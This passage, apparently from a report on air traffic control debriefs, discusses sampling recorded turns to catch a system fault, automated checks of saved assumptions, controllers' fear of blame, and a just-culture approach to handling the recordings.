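With *p* at 2%, a sample of 10 turns has an 18% chance of including the fault, 50 turns have a 64% chance, and 150 turns have a 95% chance. Reviewers also have to recognise the fault when they see it. If they recognised it only 23% of the time, like the AAR/AI group in Khanna and colleagues' experiment, reviewing 150 turns would give them about a 50% chance of finding it.

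Software can do better with faults that engineers know how to look for. If the system saves its assumption that B will hold its level, a program can compare this with what B did next and flag every case where the assumption was wrong, including those that ended well. Random samples remain useful for faults that nobody has thought of.

Staff may also fear blame. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli note that people who expect a review to lead to punishment become more defensive and share less information. Controllers have some reason to worry, because the recordings that EASA suggests may include their voices and images of their workstations. EASA points out that official safety investigations aim to prevent accidents, not to establish individual responsibility. But it also mentions internal and judicial investigations, which its paper does not cover and which may have other aims.

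The usual response in aviation is a *just culture*, in which staff can report honest mistakes without punishment but are still accountable for gross negligence. For debriefs, this means deciding in advance who may see the recordings and keeping them out of performance appraisals. Controllers could also lead the debriefs themselves, since Keiser and Arthur found that this works well with objective recordings.

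The recordings can protect controllers too, for instance by showing that the assumption about B never appeared on the screen. If debriefs regularly cover ordinary turns, being invited to one is no longer a sign that the controller did something wrong.
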